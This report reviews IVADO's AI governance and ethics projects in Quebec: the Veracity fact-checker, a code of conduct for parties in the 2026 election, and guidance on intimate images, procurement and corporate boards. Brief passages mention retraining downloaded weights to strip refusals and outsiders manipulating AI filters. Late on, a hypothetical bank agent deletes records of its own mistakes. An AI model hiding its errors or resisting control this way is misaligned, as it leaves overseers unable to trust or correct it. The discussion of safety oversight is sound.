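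Several projects are about people whom AI may harm or leave out. Reihaneh Rabbany, who also leads one of the safety group's projects, is developing an ethical framework for transferring technology to marginalized communities. Thomas Tannou studies AI-equipped homes for older people. Gaëlle Cachat-Rosset wants to make AI more acceptable to people it discriminates against, and to give them more power to use it. These aims can conflict. Someone denied a loan by a biased system has good reason not to accept that system, and knowing more about AI might strengthen the objection.

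### What the small grants can pay for

The governance group's call offered C$100,000, which would give four teams C$25,000 each if they shared it equally. IVADO's *Call for Participation* set out a 50-point scale, with a combined 20 points for scientific relevance, clarity, method, budget and feasibility, and 10 points each for fit with the group's research, an interdisciplinary approach and a commitment to equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI). Winners also had to take part in the group's scientific activities, so the call brought new people as well as new projects into the program.

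The ethics group's second call offered each team more money, up to C$40,000 per project. Budgets of this size can cover legal analysis, a few dozen interviews or a short experiment with volunteers, but not a two-year study of 500 hospital patients to see whether a new rule on AI made their care safer.

### A fact-checking tool

Of the two groups' projects, the work on fact-checking is the furthest along in public use. Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at Université de Montréal, co-led the team that built Veracity, a tool that estimates how reliable a claim is. Veracity came out of the work of R³AI's governance group, according to IVADO's *Une IA transparente pour vérifier l’information* (2026). In May 2026, the Canadian Senate added it to the resources available to senators and their staff.

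A user pastes in a headline, a passage or a claim. Veracity then works through four steps:

1. It asks a language model what the model already knows about the claim from its training.
2. It searches outside sources and weights them by credibility, so a news agency counts for more than an obscure website.
3. It gives the claim a reliability score from 0 to 100 percent.
4. It explains the score in plain language and lists the sources it consulted.

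Veracity reports that a claim is probably inaccurate, that the sources are weak, or that it could not verify the information, rather than calling anything "completely false". Godbout's team chose this cautious wording to encourage people to check for themselves. The wording also reflects Godbout's research, which suggests that language models can help correct false beliefs because they keep giving patient, factual replies in conversations where a friend might lose their temper.

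Godbout and IVADO acknowledge several weaknesses in Veracity. During a demonstration, Reddit appeared among the sources, which surprised Godbout. The tool has particular difficulty with French, either because there are fewer French sources or because search tools index them less well. For one French claim that Veracity rated 0 percent reliable, the top source was Wikipedia. The score can change slightly when someone submits the same claim twice, and the tool handles questions that depend on an unstated date poorly. Veracity also gives each source a fixed credibility rating, so a newspaper that started publishing invented stories would keep its good rating until someone changed it. The team is working on ratings that adjust.

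Veracity runs on Llama 3.3, a model from the American company Meta. Godbout's team adapted it with a series of instructions but does not control the model. If the model learned a political bias in training, the instructions might not remove it. Showing the sources helps, because a user can see when the only source is one Reddit thread. But the list does not prove that those sources determined the score, since the model also uses what it learned in training. The safety group's work on faithful self-explanations addresses the same problem.

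The Senate's decision is a sign of interest in the tool but little evidence of its accuracy. A better test would be to run the tool on 1,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged and compare the results, separately for English and French. What users do with the results also matters, because the careful wording and list of sources would make little difference if most people read only the score.

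### Over-trust, ethics training and protective technologies

IVADO lists no findings yet for the other three projects in this part of the program that come closest to testing a remedy.

Vera Bekes of McGill and Nizar Bouguila of Concordia University are evaluating ways to make AI more transparent so that vulnerable people do not trust it too much. To measure this, researchers have to distinguish justified doubt from general suspicion. Suppose an AI health adviser gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If a warning leads people to reject 15 of the bad answers and only 5 of the good ones, the warning works. If it leads them to reject 5 of the bad answers and 20 of the good ones, they are rejecting a quarter of each, so the warning has made them more suspicious without helping them tell good answers from bad.

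Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, leads Embedded EthiCS, a project on training ethical computer scientists. Harvard runs a program of the same name, in which philosophers teach ethics inside computer science courses. For instance, a student learning to build a recommendation system would discuss in the same week what it should recommend to a 13-year-old. It would be fairly easy to find out whether students can spot more ethical problems after such a course, but much harder to find out whether they build safer products five years later, because employers also influence what engineers do.

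Ulrich Aïvodji of ÉTS, an engineering school in Montreal, and Annie Pullen Sansfaçon, a professor of social work at Université de Montréal, study protective optimization technologies. These let people outside a system reduce the harm it does to them, without help from its owner. In the classic case, a navigation app sends thousands of cars down a quiet street. Residents have no control over the app, but they can persuade the city to install speed bumps, which slow the route enough that the app chooses another.

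A protective technology can move harm as well as reduce it, since traffic kept off one street may go to the next. Protective technologies also depend on outsiders being able to influence an AI system against its owner's wishes, which the safety group's research on robust web agents tries to prevent. A job applicant may reword a CV to get past a biased filter, and a fraudster may use the same trick to hide a criminal record, so engineers cannot tell from the trick alone whom to stop.

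### Four pieces of public guidance

The research groups publish for other researchers, but IVADO also writes for people who have to make decisions about AI now. The table covers its main guidance of 2026, including a code of conduct from 2025 that gained most of its support in August 2026.

| Guidance | Who wrote it | Main requests | Does it bind anyone? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct for Quebec's political parties | Catherine Régis, Christian Gagné and Marc-Antoine Dilhac | Be open about the use of AI and do not deceive voters | No, it is a public promise | Nobody outside the parties |
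| Report on AI-made intimate images | Daniela Rojas and Claudia Del Pozo | Remove images faster, train police and set minimum rules for platforms | No, it advises governments | Does not apply |
| 48 practices for buying AI | CIRAIG, a research centre, with support from ECPAR | Question the need for AI and reduce its environmental impact | Not unless a buyer writes them into a contract | The buyer, if anyone |
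| Report on company boards | IVADO, from a discussion among experts | Teach directors about AI and modernize risk management | No | Nobody |

### The code of conduct for political parties

The code grew out of a project on AI and democracy that IVADO started in spring 2024 with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for applied work on responsible AI. IVADO and CEIMIA (2025) first reviewed the scientific literature. Régis, a law professor who directs IVADO's work on social innovation and international policy, then wrote the code with Gagné, who also helps lead a safety group project, and Dilhac, a philosopher. They invited the leaders of five parties to suggest changes. When IVADO (2025) published the proposal on 28 October, the Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ) and Québec solidaire had already endorsed its principles.

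Under IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l’utilisation de l’IA* (2025), political parties would obtain consent for the personal information their AI systems use to target voters. Anyone who received a targeted message made with AI could find out, in plain language and general terms, why they received it. Parties would not create fake social media accounts, and their chatbots would direct people to official election information. They would also disclose their use of foreign AI suppliers or data brokers, and watermark or similarly mark their own messages so that voters could recognize forgeries.

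*Proposed code of conduct for the use of AI* (Régis, Gagné and Dilhac, 2025) requires a label on AI-generated content only when no human has reviewed or approved the message. This rule is much weaker than the paper's summary of it, a pledge to "clearly label AI-generated content". A party could have AI write 1,000 personalized letters, ask a volunteer to glance at each one and click "approve", and send them all without a label.

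There is a reasonable case for the exception, because many people now use AI to correct their spelling or shorten a speech, and labelling all of it would soon make the labels meaningless. But voters who care about fake videos probably want to know that AI made a video, even if a campaign manager watched it first. The code could have required labels on all realistic AI-generated images, video and sound, and exempted text that a person had edited.

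The ban on deepfakes is also limited to those intended to deceive voters, so a party that published a fake video of an opponent could say it was an obvious joke. The code doesn't appoint anyone to judge the party's intention, and it has no penalties. Parties promise to take down content that breaks the code, and they propose a follow-up group to consider how to apply its principles and adapt Quebec law. Apart from its own principles, a party's main reason to comply would be the embarrassment of being caught. Separate laws on privacy and elections still apply.

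In March 2026, a La Presse headline listed by Régis and colleagues reported that the Parti Québécois would support rules on AI only if Éric Duhaime, the leader of the Conservative Party of Quebec, agreed too. The condition made some sense, because a party that gives up a campaign tool while its rivals keep it could be at a disadvantage. On 24 August, six weeks before the election, IVADO (2026) announced that the Parti Québécois and the Quebec Liberal Party had joined the CAQ and Québec solidaire, forming a group of four that did not include the Conservatives.

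The parties described their promises differently. Brigitte Legault, the CAQ's director, said the party had committed to not using AI at all during the campaign. Ruba Ghazal of Québec solidaire said all parties had agreed not to use it for electoral purposes. The 2025 proposal sets conditions for using AI rather than banning it. The Liberals and the Parti Québécois promised only to follow the code or to be transparent and responsible. A voter who read Ghazal's statement could therefore have expected a campaign without AI, which two of the four parties had not promised.

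### The campaign before the October election

*The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election* reports that 63 percent of Quebecers were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated content could manipulate the public, compared with 53 percent who were that concerned about disinformation in general.

The campaign seems to have been calmer than feared. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Weekly Update 1* (2026), which covered the period up to early September, identified no major incident. Three days after the election, Agence Science-Presse's *L’IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-made content had not had the impact people might have feared.

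The evidence doesn't support crediting the code for the quiet campaign in Quebec. Agence Science-Presse also found no sign that AI had affected the results of other recent elections, so a quiet campaign is about what one would expect with or without a code. AI can also do harm without changing a result, for example if a fake recording humiliates a candidate who still wins.

In late September, Régis and Amélie Côté, who also works at IVADO, wrote in Tolerance.ca's *L'IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec* (2026) that the use of AI in the campaign came more from citizens than from politicians. This is encouraging about the parties, but Régis helped write the code and is not an independent judge of its success. No outside group appears to have checked the parties' messages against the code. An audit would be difficult because the parties hold the information about which messages AI produced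 and whether a person approved them.

The awkward case that arose involved the Conservatives, who had not signed the code. White (2026), in *Le livre d’Éric Duhaime écrit en grande partie par l’IA*, listed a Radio-Canada headline according to which the publisher of a book by Conservative leader Éric Duhaime had confirmed that AI wrote much of it. Even if the party had signed, the book might not have needed a label, because a book is not clearly a party message and a publisher normally reviews a text before printing it.

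The larger gap is that the code covers parties but not the AI chatbots that voters increasingly use for political information. The Media Ecosystem Observatory estimates that about one in five Quebecers used AI during the campaign to compare parties and candidates, according to Agence Science-Presse. If a commercial chatbot misstates a party's position on rent control, no party has breached the code. The code asks parties to start a dialogue with online platforms, but chatbot companies have not signed any commitments.

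### Intimate images

As part of its cooperation with Mexico on AI, IVADO commissioned Eon Institute to write the October report on intimate images. Under Côté's direction, Rojas and Del Pozo compared Canadian and Mexican laws and policies and interviewed nine experts from the two countries. Nine interviews are enough to identify obstacles that don't appear in the written law, but too few to show how common each one is.

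The main conclusion of IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l'IA* (2026) is that passing a law does not guarantee protection. Mexico already has the *Ley Olimpia*, a set of reforms against sharing intimate images without consent, but enforcement varies by state. According to the paper, only 0.5 percent of Mexican complaints about such images reach the courts. Canada changed its laws in June 2026 but was still considering how to regulate platforms.

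The report recommends specialized training for police and courts, better support for victims, faster removal of images, and minimum standards for platforms that Canada and Mexico would set together. The standards would be joint because a website can operate in one country and harm someone in another. They would also have more influence on large American companies than either country's rules alone.

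These measures mostly apply after someone has made an image. Developers can act earlier by training image generators to refuse requests for such images and testing whether users can get around the refusals, which relates to the safety group's research on misuse. But anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to remove the refusals, so police and platforms would still have to deal with these images.

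### Buying AI

IVADO, CEIMIA and Future Earth Canada sponsored a guide to responsible purchasing whose 48 practices are almost entirely about the environment. According to IVADO (2026), the guide is mainly for purchasing specialists in public bodies. CIRAIG, a research centre attached to Université du Québec à Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal, researched and wrote it. The Quebec government gave advice and sat on the expert committee.

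The guide has six steps, from defining the need to measuring and publishing the system's performance. In the first step, buyers consider whether they need AI at all, which is unusual advice from an organization that promotes AI adoption. For example, a clerk may sort a town's 40 emails a day just as well as an AI system and use much less electricity. R³AI's own definition of responsible AI does not include the question of whether AI is needed.

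The advice could become legally binding through contracts. Another of the six steps is preparing the specifications for suppliers, where a public body could set a limit on energy use that the winning supplier would have to meet. Buyers could also set safety requirements, such as reporting every unauthorized action by an AI agent. The guide encourages organizations to begin with easy changes that have a large effect, and includes a chart to help them choose. That is sensible for energy use but could be misleading for safety, because a rare and serious failure may be expensive to prevent.

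### Company boards

The December report is for corporate board members. Ann-Frances Cameron of HEC Montréal led a discussion among five specialists, including Régis, and IVADO developed the text from it. An editorial committee that also included Régis approved the text. CFREF supported the publication.

According to IVADO's *Gouvernance de l’IA en entreprise* (2026), 93 percent of companies in the TSX 60, an index of 60 large Canadian companies, identified AI as an important risk in 2026, up from 75 percent a year earlier. The share that reported direct board supervision of AI rose from 58 to 87 percent.

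These figures measure what companies report, and a board could truthfully report that it supervises AI after one presentation a year from the head of technology. IVADO notes that few companies describe what they do to manage the risks, which would be more useful information. The figures also cover some of the country's largest firms. A company with 30 employees may use the same AI agents without any director who understands them.

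The report's first two recommendations are that companies teach directors about AI and change risk management so that AI becomes part of strategic decisions. The third is that governments set clear policies, because Canada has no coherent national standards. A company can act on the first two immediately, but it may have less reason to do so if competitors save money by doing nothing. The Parti Québécois saw the same problem in the code for parties, and binding rules would solve it in both cases.

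### The 2026 governance workshop

In 2026, IVADO and AISSAI, a French centre for AI and science, organized a series of events on AI governance, including a workshop in Montreal from 14 to 18 September. Colette Brin of Université Laval and Sonia Desmoulin of the University of Nantes were responsible for the workshop. Brin also works on one of the governance group's projects.

The workshop gave one day each to the media, the arts, justice and social services, and health, according to IVADO's *Adapter la gouvernance de l’IA à des enjeux sectoriels*. A conference on the fifth day addressed how to find common principles without neglecting the needs of each field. Organizing the discussion by profession brings out differences such as how easily an AI mistake can be corrected, since a newspaper can print a correction the next morning but a court may have already sent someone to prison. But this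 approach has no natural place for risks that come from a powerful model itself and could affect every profession at once. IVADO's 2025 workshop on safety guarantees started from those risks.

### Does this work belong to AI safety?

CIFAR defines safety research broadly enough to include work of this kind. The argument is that people and institutions determine whether a technical fault becomes a disaster. Suppose an AI agent at a bank begins deleting the records of its own mistakes. A good monitoring tool may detect this, but the bank is safer only if an employee believes the warning, has the authority to stop the agent and will not lose their job for doing so. Research on over-trust and company boards could make these conditions more likely.

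Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He has used the mock name "AI notkilleveryoneism" to separate that danger from the many other things people now call AI safety. On this view, a broad label lets an institution appear to deal with the worst risks while it works on easier ones. Some ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias, argue instead that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

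The worry that R³AI's governance and ethics work distracts from AI safety is stronger for public attention than for money. The governance group's whole funding call cost about 15 percent of what one safety group could receive in a year, so cancelling it would pay for very little technical research. Public attention is scarcer, and when IVADO addressed political parties and public purchasers in 2026, it talked about voter deception and environmental damage. Both are good subjects, but neither would prepare an official for an AI system that resists human control.

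The projects differ in whether their results could change what someone does with a dangerous model. Jiang's work on rare failures and Jean-Sébastien Dessureault's tests of alignment under pressure could lead a developer to delay a release. The study of over-trust could indirectly influence how a dangerous model is handled, if its lessons also apply to engineers who approve an agent's actions. The project on EDI disclosure in company reports almost certainly would not affect such decisions, but fair treatment is worth studying for its own sake.

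The two kinds of work may be easiest to connect in the report for boards. Its advice on risk management is general enough to cover severe risks, and directors do not need technical training to ask who in the company can shut down an AI agent, how long that would take, and when someone last tried it.
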